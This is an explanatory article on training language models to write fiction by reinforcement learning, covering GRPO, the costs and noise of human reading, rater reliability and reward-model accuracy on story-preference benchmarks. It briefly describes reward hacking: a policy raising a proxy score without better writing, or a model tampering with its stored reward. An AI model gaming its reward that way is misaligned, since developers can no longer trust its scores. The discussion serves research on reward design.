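# How an AI system can learn to judge creative quality when human feedback is slow, sparse or costly

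## Why is it hard to give a training system a score for a novel?

Some AI systems learn by trial and error. A scoring rule gives each output a number, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Teaching such a system to write novels therefore requires a score for every novel it writes. A short program can score an answer to a maths problem in a fraction of a second, but most people would trust a novel's score only if it came from someone who had read the book, which takes most of a working day.

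### How a language model learns from a score

A language model is a program that takes in text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To write, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Most of its training is next-word training, in which developers feed it an enormous body of existing text and adjust its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The rule that scores an output is called the objective function, and training tries to raise or lower that score. In next-word training, the score takes very little computation because the existing text already contains the right answer. But the objective function scores one token at a time. Predicting a sentence from a bad thriller improves the score just as predicting one from *Middlemarch*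 does, and the calculation doesn't measure whether the book as a whole is any good.

In training by reward, the model writes a complete text, a person or a program scores it, and the score is the reward. Researchers call the model the policy, meaning a way of choosing what to write next, and call each complete text it produces during training a rollout. Nobody has to know in advance what the ideal text looks like. A developer who wanted fantasy novels as good as an admired author's would only need a way to tell which of several attempts came closer to that standard.

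Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common method for turning rewards into changes in the policy. Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, as a variant of an older method that needed more memory. For one prompt, say a request for a novel about a lighthouse keeper, the policy writes a group of rollouts. Each rollout i receives a reward r_i, and the method converts that reward into an advantage A_i:

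A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's scores are. Suppose four novels get 4, 5, 7 and 8 out of ten. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.58. Dividing each score's distance from the mean by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.26, −0.63, +0.63 and +1.26. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the two higher-scoring novels and lowers it for the tokens in the other two, with a stronger push where the advantage is further from zero. A cap, commonly 20%, removes any benefit from shifting a token's probability further than that in one round.

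The advantages depend only on how the scores within a group compare. Four dreadful novels with scores of 1, 2, 4 and 5 produce the same advantages as the four above, and so do four nearly indistinguishable ones with scores of 6.4, 6.5, 6.7 and 6.8. The last case should worry anyone who wants to train on readers' verdicts, because a tenth of a point may reflect only a reader's mood that afternoon, yet the division makes it count as much as a whole point does among the dreadful novels. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among the method's known biases that the advantages become larger as the scores in a group vary less.

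The method learns nothing when all the scores are the same. If all four novels get 7, each reward minus the mean is zero, so every advantage is zero (implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero) and no probability changes. *DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, found that such groups became more frequent as training on maths went on, because the policy got every answer right for more of the prompts. The researchers threw away the tied groups and kept generating new ones. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), a project that trains a model to rate image quality, 3,282 of 20,832 groups (15.75%) had identical rewards throughout. Discarding and replacing them took about 1.87 times as many sampled outputs and lengthened training by roughly 40%, which the team decided was too much.

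Rating images is very different from rating fiction, so the share of ties for novels could be higher or lower. But a tie between novels would certainly take longer to discover, because someone has to read all four books, about 27 hours of reading, before anyone can know that the group was useless.

### Four difficulties that go by one name

Scoring a novel involves four separate feedback problems, which people tend to group together under the word "sparse". Solving one can leave the others unsolved or make them worse.

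Feedback on a novel is expensive because each score takes hours of a reader's time. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), a paper on training models to tell stories, treats human evaluation as the gold standard for creative writing but acknowledges that it is expensive and time-consuming. This is the most ordinary of the four difficulties, since a developer with enough money could hire enough readers.

Feedback is also sparse, meaning there are few scores relative to the number of choices made. A 100,000-word novel involves at least 100,000 token choices, but the reader gives it a single score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that GRPO applies that same score to every token, so a superb first chapter is penalized if a botched ending lowers the book's score. Spending more money would not help much, because each reading would still produce only one score for the whole book, even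 if it were free and instant.

Delay also makes novels hard to score. A single reader's verdict takes about a day, but a book's standing after ten years takes ten years to measure, and by then the model that wrote it is long obsolete. The later measure is arguably closer to what people mean by a great novel, since it can take years to become evident that a book has moved its readers, let alone a culture. Hiring more readers does not shorten that wait. Slow evaluation is a problem in other fields too. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its account of a model trained to reason, that it had made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning for software engineering because each evaluation took so long.

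Finally, feedback is noisy. Two readers of the same book give different scores, and one reader may give different scores in different weeks. *Rewarding Creativity* identifies low agreement between annotators as a standing problem of human evaluation. In the simplest model, each reader's score equals the book's true quality plus a personal deviation, and the deviations are independent, with standard deviation σ. Averaging n readers' scores then leaves an error of σ/√n. Halving the error therefore takes four readers instead of one, which raises the reading time for one novel to 27 hours. The model also assumes that each book has one true quality, which is far from obvious for fiction.

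### Why mathematics and code are easier

DeepSeek's reasoning model shows what training by reward can do when most of these troubles are absent. For maths problems with a definite result, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, and a rule compared it with the known solution. For programming problems, software ran the model's code against prepared test cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that learned from such checks alone, trained for 10,400 steps and gave 16 answers to each of 32 questions at every step. That makes about 5.3 million answers, and no person had to grade them. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

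The feedback in that run was sparse. In the later part of training, an answer could be up to 65,536 tokens long, a good fraction of a novel, and its correctness was checked only once, at the end. Training still worked, most likely because there were millions of cheap, immediate and reliable scores. With that many, the system gradually learns to distinguish good choices from the bad ones that happened to appear alongside them. Sparse scores seem to be a serious obstacle mainly when a developer can get only a few of them, as is usual with novels.

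*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, lists five properties that make a task easy to train on: everyone agrees what a good solution is, each check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check tracks quality closely, and solutions can be ranked by degree rather than just marked right or wrong. Novels fail on the first two. They can meet the third only if a developer hires a crowd of readers, and the fourth is doubtful because readers differ so much. On the fifth, novels have, if anything, an advantage over maths, since some are better than others. Wei also points out that some things take much longer to check than to propose, such as a new diet, which anyone can invent in a sentence but which would take years of study to confirm. A novel from a language model belongs in this group, because the model can write 100,000 words far faster than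 a person can read them.

A program can check some features of a novel, such as its length or whether it repeats whole paragraphs. These checks catch failures, but they do little to distinguish a good book from a competent one. *StoryAlign* (2026), a study of how to score machine-written stories, gives the reason: rule-based checkers need a clear correct answer to compare against, and writing has none.

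When no rule can supply the reward, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to do so. They collect preference pairs, each consisting of two texts and a record of which one a person judged better, and train the reward model to predict such judgments for texts it has not seen. It can then score a rollout in moments. But the score is a proxy, a measure that is easier to obtain than the quality the developer cares about, and a policy may find ways to raise the score without improving that quality. Continuing to train after true quality stops rising with the score is called over-optimization. DeepSeek avoided reward models for maths and code for this reason. *DeepSeek-R1* lists writing among its unsolved problems because a dependable reward model for it is hard to build. For tasks without a reliable signal, the company limited training by reward to a few hundred steps.

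### What it would cost to have people read everything

A person needs several hours to read a novel before scoring it. In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and put the average silent reading rate for English fiction at 260 words a minute, with most adults between 200 and 320. At 250 words a minute, a 100,000-word novel takes 6.7 hours. It would take 8.3 hours at 200 words a minute and 5.2 hours at 320. These figures don't include time for taking notes or thinking about the book.

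The total reading time also depends on the number of rollouts. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that trained a small model to write short stories. It took 160 steps, with 8 prompts per step and 5 rollouts per prompt, which makes 6,400 rollouts. This is a small run; DeepSeek's maths model went through more than 800 times as many. If the 6,400 texts were novels and each novel had one reader, the reading would take about 43,000 hours. At perhaps 2,000 hours a year, that is more than twenty years of full-time work, and it would produce only one noisy opinion per book.

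With a reward model, people would judge a fixed set of pairs once and the model would make the later judgements, but the first set would still require a lot of reading. A set of 10,000 pairs with three readers per pair would be modest by current standards. *StoryAlign* describes an existing collection of 43,827 human-labelled pairs of creative writing, and DeepSeek used 66,000 pairs for the reward model that rated helpfulness, although another language model compared those. Each reader has to read both texts in a pair, so 10,000 pairs would require 60,000 readings. The table gives the hours for three text lengths; the middle one is the average length of the human-written stories in the 2026 training set.

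| | 500-word story | 2,387-word story | 100,000-word novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 2 minutes | 9.5 minutes | 6.7 hours |
| 6,400 rollouts, one reader each | 213 hours | about 1,020 hours | about 43,000 hours |
| 10,000 pairs, three readers per pair | 2,000 hours | about 9,500 hours | 400,000 hours |

A reward model for novels would therefore take 400,000 hours of reading, or two hundred years for one full-time reader. That is over nine times what it would take to read every rollout of the small run directly. The reward model saves labour only if the developer uses it on more than 60,000 rollouts, which a large run or several small ones would easily exceed. At the scale of DeepSeek's maths training, reading the novels directly would take about 35 million hours, far more than the reward model needs. Even so, nobody is likely to commit 400,000 hours to a first attempt, particularly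 since the policy's books will change as it learns and may no longer resemble the ones the readers compared.

The pair figure assumes that every pair consists of two books the reader has not read before. A reader who finishes five novels can compare ten pairs among them, which would cut the hours to a quarter, but each comparison would provide less independent evidence. Methods like this help, but they do not change the order of magnitude. Using 500-word stories does, because the same 10,000 pairs then take 2,000 hours, which is one person's working year, and a team could finish them in a few weeks. This makes it tempting to gather judgments on very short texts and hope that they carry over to long ones.

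Researchers have worked on five kinds of substitute for having people read whole novels. A reward model can learn from people's preferences over stories short enough to read in quantity. An AI judge, a general language model prompted to score or compare texts without training on preference pairs for the task, can use a rubric, a written list of criteria with instructions for scoring each. The policy can learn from existing books, so no one has to rate anything new. Judgments of scenes or chapters, which a person can read in minutes, can be combined into a judgment of the whole book. Early signs, such as the responses of a book's first readers, can stand in for its reputation in ten years.

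## What should the score measure, and do readers agree on it?

To judge how good a proxy each of these five substitutes is, we have to say what it stands in for. This is hard for novels because people mean different things when they call one good. They may mean that they enjoyed it, that well-read critics admire it, that it does something new and worth doing, or that people still read it a century later. Many books meet all four descriptions, so the difference rarely matters in conversation, but a developer who needs one number per book has to choose which meaning to measure.

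### Where the possible targets part

Readers' enjoyment on finishing a book is the easiest target to collect, and a sensible one for a publisher of holiday reading. But enjoyment can differ sharply from critical opinion. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) cites work by Porter and Machery in which lay readers often preferred AI-generated texts to those of canonical authors, including Shakespeare. This could mean that the AI texts were better, or that untrained readers' first impressions are a poor guide to the quality of Shakespeare's work. More data of the same kind would not settle which is right, because the two conclusions rest on different ideas of "better".

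The philosopher David Hume made the classic case for the second conclusion in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757). He granted that beauty lies in the reader's feeling and not in the book, which seems to imply that no one's taste can be wrong. But he noted that nobody takes seriously a person who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby beside Milton. He argued that some people are better judges because they have good sense, fine perception, practice, experience comparing many works and freedom from prejudice, and that the joint verdict of such critics is the standard of taste. He illustrated fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel. One detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather thong.

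No physical test can confirm a judgment of a novel. The closest substitute Hume offered was time, since fashion and envy fade and Homer, who pleased Athens and Rome, still pleased Paris and London two thousand years later. On this view, the experts' verdict and lasting reputation should eventually agree, but that can take a long time. Hume himself thought it absurd to rank John Bunyan beside Joseph Addison, yet *The Pilgrim's Progress* has since outlasted Addison's essays by a wide margin. In 1901 the Swedish Academy gave the first Nobel Prize in Literature to Sully Prudhomme while Tolstoy was alive. *Moby-Dick* sold poorly after its publication in 1851, and few people remembered it when Herman Melville died in 1891, but critics revived it in the 1920s. A system would have learned opposite judgments of the book from scores collected in 1852 and in 1952. Even the later score would not measure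 the text alone, because books become popular partly by already being popular.

Creativity researchers usually start from the idea that creative work is both original and valuable. *On the Creativity of Large Language Models* (2023) assesses language models using the philosopher Margaret Boden's three criteria, which require a creative product to be new, surprising and valuable. A page of random words is new but worthless, while a skilful imitation of a Sherlock Holmes story may give great pleasure without being new. Originality also depends on what already exists, so the hundredth novel in a fresh style deserves a lower score than the first. A reader who scores each novel on its own can't tell the difference, which matters when a policy writes thousands of them.

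### What it would mean for a score to represent "write good novels"

A loss function is an objective function that training tries to lower. Researchers often talk of finding one that is "aligned with" a goal, such as one of these targets. In "Four usages of 'loss' in AI" (2022), the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner asked what a person should expect to observe if someone claimed to have written a loss function perfectly aligned with "write good novels". He considered three readings of this claim.

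- The model can reach a low loss only if it has, in physical fact, written a good novel. This has to hold for the actual readers and computers that produce the score, so it excludes a bad book that fools the readers and a model that tampers with the stored number.
- In some mathematical idealization of the training problem, only text from what people rightly consider good novels minimizes the loss. Turner immediately asked which idealization. The word "rightly" also brings back the whole dispute about targets.
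- Training a model on this loss, in a particular setup, does in fact produce a model that people can easily prompt to write high-quality novels.

A loss can satisfy the third reading without measuring quality. Next-word training does not measure whether a book is good, but it could satisfy this reading if the resulting model wrote well when asked. An accurate measure of quality could still fail if a model trained on it stopped improving before it wrote well.

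Turner concluded that people should stop describing loss functions as representing goals. A loss is a computation during training that changes the model's internal workings. He recommended that developers state how they want the model to think and act, and separately explain why they expect their chosen loss and training setup to produce such a model.

One commenter on the essay agreed with most of it but wanted to keep a few words to name problems that nobody has yet made clear. Another pointed out that the function can already be computed by having several people read the novel and pooling their scores. This takes as long as the reading does, and it provides no gradient, meaning no calculation of how each of the model's internal numbers should change to improve the score, so it can only serve as a reward. The commenter proposed training a second network to predict the readers' scores, which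 amounts to a reward model.

Another commenter replied that readers would have to reflect for years before their ratings could guide a system to truly great novels, because a book's effect often takes that long to show. This commenter added that a novel is only partly responsible for its greatness, which also depends on a culture choosing to associate a beautiful insight with the book that helped provoke it. The first commenter answered that computing the function would then just take a really long time.

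That answer deals with the wait but not with the second claim, that a culture partly makes a book great after publication. If that is true, the same text could become great in one history and stay obscure in another, and no score based on the text alone can be right in both. At best, it could estimate the book's chances of becoming great. This problem is close to fatal if the score is meant to measure lasting reputation, but it hardly matters if the score is meant to measure a reader's enjoyment on finishing the book.

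Other replies defended a more modest use of the idea. One held that it often helps to ask whether bad behavior will receive a high loss, since training tends to correct whatever scores badly. Another proposed that a reward function represents its designer's intention well enough if it rarely rewards the wrong thing. For novels, a developer can investigate how often the score ranks the worse of two books higher, using books of the kind the policy writes, but someone still has to judge which book is worse.

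### How far expert panels agree

The psychologist Teresa Amabile turned something like Hume's joint verdict into a procedure called the consensual assessment technique. People who work in a field independently rate a set of products for creativity, judging each product against the others. The researcher gives them no definition of creativity or list of criteria, and averages their ratings. *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (2025) reports that panels have two to forty judges, around ten on average, and often reach a reliability between 0.7 and 0.9, where 1 would mean the ratings contain no error.

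Readers may share a judgment even when they cannot spell out the criteria behind it. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested how well one language model could convey about 1,200 concepts to another. The first model labelled texts according to a written instruction, and the second tried to reconstruct that instruction from the labels. Concepts such as "joke ends with surprise" were conveyed well, but the paper's projections suggest that some others, such as "comic voice", will be hard to convey even between much larger models. People still showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of these harder concepts. The limits apply to language models, so two novelists might still be able to explain comic voice to each other. But the results suggest that a quality can be hard to write into a rubric even when readers agree on it.

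In *Art or Artifice?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues (2023) also used expert judges, but gave them specific questions. The researchers based the questions on the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which assess the fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration of a person's thinking. They asked eight people with training or careers in writing how they would look for each of these qualities in a short story, then grouped the 126 suggestions into 14 yes-or-no tests. One test is whether the ending feels natural and earned, and another is whether the story works both on the surface and as subtext. A story's score is the number of tests it passes.

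Ten other experts then applied the tests to 48 stories averaging 1,400 words. Twelve were from *The New Yorker*. For each of these, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 each wrote a story of similar length from a one-sentence summary of the plot. Three experts judged each group of four stories without knowing who had written them, and gave a reason for every answer. Judging a group took 2 to 2.5 hours and paid $80. The *New Yorker* stories passed 84.7% of the tests, against 30.0% for Claude, 27.9% for GPT-4 and 8.7% for GPT-3.5, and the experts ranked the human story first 89% of the time. Developers have since replaced all three models, so these pass rates are no guide to current systems, but the measurements of agreement between experts are less out of date.

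Chakrabarty and colleagues measured agreement on single tests with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. It averaged 0.41. The experts agreed most on subtext and originality of theme, both at 0.66, and least on whether the story holds together and on its balance of scene and summary, both at 0.27. On the total number of tests passed, the experts' scores had a correlation of 0.69. The two statistics are not directly comparable, but a total should be steadier than its parts because some of the errors in 14 answers cancel. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (Liu, Joshi and Dawson, 2026) favours separate measures for individual features of a narrative over one benchmark of overall quality. The steadiness of a total counts somewhat against that advice, but separate measures,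 unlike a total, help a writer see what to fix.

Experts would probably agree less than 0.69, perhaps much less, if their judgments were used as rewards in GRPO. The 0.69 came from stories that ranged from GPT-3.5's to those of celebrated authors, and judges agree more easily when the differences are large. GRPO compares one policy's attempts at one prompt, which are likely to be much closer in quality.

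### How many readers a stable score needs

A panel's reliability can be high even when each of its members is quite unreliable. Suppose the differences between books that readers agree on contribute variance T to the scores, and each reader's personal deviation contributes variance E. The reliability of one reader is r = T / (T + E), which is also the correlation to expect between two readers who score the same books. Averaging k readers leaves T alone and shrinks E to E/k. The reliability of the average, R, is then

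R = T / (T + E/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, and solving it for the number of readers gives

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

On the test about metaphor, idiom and allusion, Chakrabarty and colleagues' experts agreed with a kappa of 0.37. For yes-or-no judgments, kappa is close to the reliability of one judge, so 0.37 can serve as r. Reaching a reliability of 0.9 then takes 0.9 × 0.63 / (0.37 × 0.1) = 15.3 readers, so 16 are needed. At 6.7 hours per reading, 16 readers would spend about 107 hours on one novel. The table gives other cases.

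| Reliability of one reader | Average of 3 readers | Average of 10 readers | Readers needed for 0.9 | Reading time per novel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 104 | 697 hours |
| 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.71 | 36 | 241 hours |
| 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 16 | 107 hours |
| 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 5 | 34 hours |

The formula can also be used to estimate a single judge's reliability from that of a group. If ten judges in a consensual assessment together reach a reliability between 0.7 and 0.9, each of them alone has a reliability between about 0.19 and 0.47. The method's good results therefore come from combining ten judges' ratings, not from experts who are unusually consistent.

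### Noise and taste

The formula treats every personal deviation as error. Some of it is, such as the effect of a headache or a noisy train. But a reader who dislikes unreliable narrators will dislike them next month too, and that is a taste. Noise changes when the same person judges again, whereas taste stays roughly the same, so repeated judgments can separate them. Suppose different readers' scores correlate at 0.37 and one reader's scores on two occasions correlate at 0.80. Assuming everyone uses the scale in the same way, 37% of the variation comes from differences between books that readers agree on, 43% from individual taste and only 20% from noise. Averaging 16 readers makes both kinds of deviation disappear from the score. The noise is no loss, but more than half of what readers consistently felt about the books goes with it. (These figures are invented. Measuring them for novels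 would mean paying people to read the same novel twice, and by the second time they would know the ending.)

Averaging over different tastes can reward a book that nobody loves. Suppose ten readers score three novels. Five give the first novel 10 and the second 3, the other five do the opposite, and everyone gives the third a 7. The averages are 6.5, 6.5 and 7. Under GRPO the advantages are −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41, so training makes the policy more likely to write the third novel and less likely to write the other two, even though every reader gave one of those two a 10. With a thousand readers split the same way, the averages would be very stable, but the advantages would be exactly the same.

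A similar split appears in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), which compared the judgments of 28 readers with Master of Fine Arts (MFA) training and 516 college-educated general readers. When the AI excerpts came from models that had only been prompted, the odds that an MFA-trained reader would choose the human excerpt for quality were nearly eight times the odds of choosing the AI one. The general readers leaned the other way, picking the AI excerpt in 50–62% of trials, depending on the model. An average that counted every reader equally would give the general readers 95% of the weight. Agreement on quality was 0.41 among the MFA-trained readers but only 0.08 among the general readers, so any two general readers agreed barely more often than chance, even though their overall preference as a group was statistically clear.

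A kappa of 0.08 could result from varied tastes or careless clicking. The researchers attribute it to inherently diverse tastes, but kappa alone can't distinguish the two. *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. Sixty people each read 100 pairs of 150-word snippets and chose the snippet they preferred in each pair. Agreement between them was minimal. A model trained on 90 of one person's choices predicted that person's other choices with 75.8% accuracy, while the best model of the majority vote reached 67.7%. If the disagreement were only noise, the majority vote should have been easier to predict than one person's choice, because voting cancels some of the noise. It was harder, which suggests that much of the disagreement was stable personal taste. The snippets were too short to have a plot, so the result covers style and subject matter but not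 how readers respond to a story's structure.

Marco and colleagues looked for groups of like-minded readers in five existing datasets with 101 annotators and 1,471 stories. They described each story by 17 measurable features, trained a separate model to predict each annotator's preferences, and grouped the annotators by which features mattered most. They found two groups. One, mostly lay readers, gave weight to readability, sentence structure and varied vocabulary. The other, mostly experts, gave more weight to thematic variety, rhythm, rhetorical variety and shifts in emotion. The researchers take this as evidence against a universal standard of good writing. However, the lay readers and experts came mostly from different datasets, so the groups may partly reflect differences in what they read. The lay readers in one dataset compared film synopses by a small model and ordinary writers, while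 the experts in another compared AI stories with stories from *The New Yorker*. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* is more convincing on the narrower point that training changes preferences, because both kinds of reader judged AI and human excerpts within one study.

### Scoring for a group or for one reader

A developer can average the scores of different groups of readers separately. In the example of the three novels, each half of the readers then has its favourite ranked first, and the policy can learn to write differently depending on whom the book is for. Each group should consist of people who respond alike, so the groups don't have to be experts and everyone else. Each group also needs its own panel, with 13 readers for a reliability of 0.9 if they agree as much as the MFA-trained readers did (0.41).

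Each reader can also have a personal score. Chung and colleagues found that 15 choices were enough to predict a reader's preferences with around 70% accuracy. Reading 15 pairs takes about 18 minutes with 150-word snippets, but 200 hours with novels. Asking readers about their tastes in a survey did little to improve the predictions. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (2025) fits an AI judge to individual experts on Chakrabarty and colleagues' tests, and tries to get more from each judgment by using the experts' written explanations as well as their answers.

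Both approaches need records of who preferred what, and common ways of cleaning data destroy those records. WritingPreferenceBench, for example, is a collection of paired texts in which three professionals evaluate each pair. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), a pair is kept only if at least two evaluators prefer the same text and the scores differ by at least one point on a scale from 0 to 3. This rule removes close calls and can turn a two-to-one split into a simple win. That is reasonable if the third evaluator made a mistake, but if she had different taste, the text she preferred is still recorded as the worse one.

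Hume thought some differences of taste were blameless, such as a man preferring Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. But he thought the opinions of readers who were inattentive, prejudiced or new to the art were simply worse. A developer who divides readers into groups must likewise decide which disagreements deserve their own score. The higher agreement among MFA-trained readers doesn't settle this, because they may perceive something in the prose that others miss, or their courses may have taught them the same conventions.

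## How well can a model learn to predict which story people prefer?

Once a developer has decided whose judgments count, the standard way to extend them to texts nobody has read is to train a reward model. On pairs of texts far shorter than a novel, the best reward models pick the one people preferred between about 65% and 82% of the time, depending on the test. Percentages from different tests are not directly comparable.

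### How choices become scores

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language model. The developer adds a final step that outputs a single number r for a whole text, in place of the probabilities for the next token. At first this number is meaningless. Training gives it a meaning through the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians proposed in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

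P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73% and 3 gives 95%. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the reader's choice, and training lowers the average loss over all pairs.

Suppose the model gives 1.2 to one story about a lighthouse keeper and 0.7 to another. From the difference of 0.5, the model estimates a 62% probability that a reader prefers the first. The loss is −ln 0.62 = 0.47 if she does and −ln 0.38 = 0.97 if she prefers the second. Training then pushes the preferred story's score up and the other's down, with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the choice she didn't make (0.38 in the first case, 0.62 in the second). If she chose the first story, the scores might move to 1.5 and 0.5, which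 raises the probability to 73% and cuts the loss to 0.31. After thousands of pairs, the developer stops training and uses the model to score new texts one at a time.

Only differences between scores affect the loss. Adding 10 to every score would not change the loss, so a score of 1.2 has no meaning by itself. This does little harm in GRPO, which compares rollouts for the same prompt.

When readers disagree, training moves the difference between the two stories' scores towards a value that matches the split. If seven in ten readers choose A, the loss is lowest when A scores 0.85 higher, because σ(0.85) is 0.7. An even split produces equal scores. In the earlier example of ten readers and three novels, every pair divides the readers five to five, so a Bradley-Terry model would give all three novels the same score and GRPO would have no signal to train on. That is arguably better than rewarding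 the compromise novel, but the scores still can't show that half the readers loved each of the other two.

A generative reward model compares two stories by writing "A" or "B" instead of outputting a score. It can do this straight away or after writing an assessment of their plots, characters and style. Writing the assessment takes more computation, but it lets a person read the stated reasons for the choice.

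### What each label records

The cheapest large source of preferences is people who vote on stories for fun. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) used votes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one user posts a premise and others reply with stories, and counted the story with more upvotes as the preferred one. Raw vote counts are misleading because earlier stories have longer to collect votes, so the researchers kept a pair only if both stories had at least ten upvotes and the winner was posted later and led by at least 25%. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed more pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 training pairs and 2,480 test pairs, with stories of about 550 words.

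This cleaning mattered more than the amount of data. A small reward model trained on much larger collections levelled off at 65% accuracy without the rule about posting times. Without balanced lengths, it levelled off at 70% and mostly picked the longer story. With the cleaned data, the best bare-score model reached 78%, compared with 73% for the best AI judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The votes reflect what one forum enjoys. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winners often had a twist or a surprising joke. In one winner, a singer bows to applause, then opens her microphone, pours out shampoo and washes her hair. The researchers also fitted a simple model to 32 features of the pairs. Its largest weight counted against sustained first-person narration, and another counted against long passages of world-building. The model predicted only 61.2% of the votes, so it is far from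 a full account of the forum's taste. Still, these weights are a concern for a developer who wants fiction like *Jane Eyre*, which is narrated in the first person, or *The Lord of the Rings*, which has long passages of world-building.

Many of the labels in *StoryAlign* are AI judgments that a person checked. Its test set has 1,133 items, each with four stories written from the same premise, and the task is to pick the best. The stories average about 3,000 words. In 624 of the items, AI systems wrote all four stories and four other AI models ranked them. When those rankings agreed well (an average Kendall's tau of at least 0.6), students of English checked the result. Otherwise, the students ranked the stories themselves. Each of the other 509 items includes one story written by a person, which the students confirmed was the best.

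Machines also made most of the roughly 94,000 training pairs. In about 30,000 of them, the losing text is a human story that a language model deliberately made worse, for instance by changing the ending so that the plot no longer made sense. The researchers had first tried pairing human stories with AI ones, but the resulting model scored below 30% on the test, probably because it learned to recognize superficial marks of AI prose. Their final model picked the best story 75.0% of the time, compared with 66.3% for GPT-4o. Several general-purpose reward models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, including one that scored 14.9%. The researchers found that such models tend to score AI stories above human ones, which is a problem in a system meant to improve AI stories.

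Professional judgments are harder to get. For *Rewarding Creativity*, screenwriters labelled 500 test pairs, each made up of two continuations of the same story. They read character profiles, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next before choosing, so their choices reflect how well each continuation fit the plan as well as how good it was to read. The best model, which writes an assessment before choosing, agreed with them on 68.3% of pairs, compared with 62.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is unclear how many of that model's training labels came from people. The main text describes more than 4,000 pairs labelled by screenwriters, plus others on which several AI models agreed, but an appendix describes the training data as machine annotations.

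*Beyond Correctness* (2025) used WritingPreferenceBench, the collection in which three professionals evaluate each pair. It covers eight genres in English and Chinese, and only part of it is fiction. Models that give only a score averaged 52.7%, barely better than chance. Among models that write an assessment, the best result was 81.8% in English but only 64.5% in Chinese.

| Study | What the test label records | Texts | Guessing | Best reward model | Comparison |
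|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | Reddit upvotes | Two stories, about 550 words | 50% | 78% | Best AI judge, 73% |
| *StoryAlign* | AI rankings that students checked, students' own rankings, or a human story they confirmed as best | Four stories, about 3,000 words | 25% | 75.0% | GPT-4o, 66.3% |
| *Rewarding Creativity* | Screenwriters' choices | Two continuations of a given plot | 50% | 68.3% | Claude 4 Sonnet, 62.0% |
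| *Beyond Correctness* | Professionals' choices | Two texts in one of eight genres | 50% | 81.8% (English), 64.5% (Chinese) | Bare-score models, 52.7% on average |

### Why the accuracies are not comparable

The scores in the table can't be used to rank the methods, because the tests differ in difficulty. Picking the best of four stories is harder than picking the better of two. If a model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve, one that gets 78% of pairs right will find the best of four only about 58% of the time. Leaving close calls out of a test also raises every method's accuracy.

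The kind of text can matter more than either. *StoryAlign* tested a widely used method of scoring stories with an AI judge. The method identified the best of four stories 94% of the time when AI systems had written all four, and 54% of the time when a person had written one of them. The 94% is probably too high, because AI models had helped to label which of those stories was best.

Fein and colleagues tried their best reward model on other people's tests and got similarly uneven results. It scored 66.8% on one set of pairs but between 47% and 54% on four others, including 47.2% on pairs from *Art or Artifice?*, where experts had readily preferred the *New Yorker* stories. Most of these tests used edited drafts of AI text, whereas the model had learned from complete human stories. But a model being trained to write also produces AI text, so these results are more relevant to using the reward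 model in training.

The reward model was also tested on new AI stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst of each set. Between 10 and 13 crowd workers then compared each pair, and they preferred the story the model had rated higher 56.4% of the time. That is a weak result for a comparison between the best and worst of 64, but disagreement among the readers may explain part of it. If they agreed as little as the general readers in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (a kappa of 0.08), two of them would make the same choice about 54% of the time, and even a perfect predictor of the majority would match a single reader at most 64% of the time.

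The studies also differ on whether writing an assessment helps. In *Rewarding Creativity*, the largest model that wrote assessments scored 68.3%, against 54.1% for a model of the same size that gave only a score. In Fein and colleagues' study, by contrast, a generative model scored 78% when it answered immediately and 72% when it wrote its reasons first.

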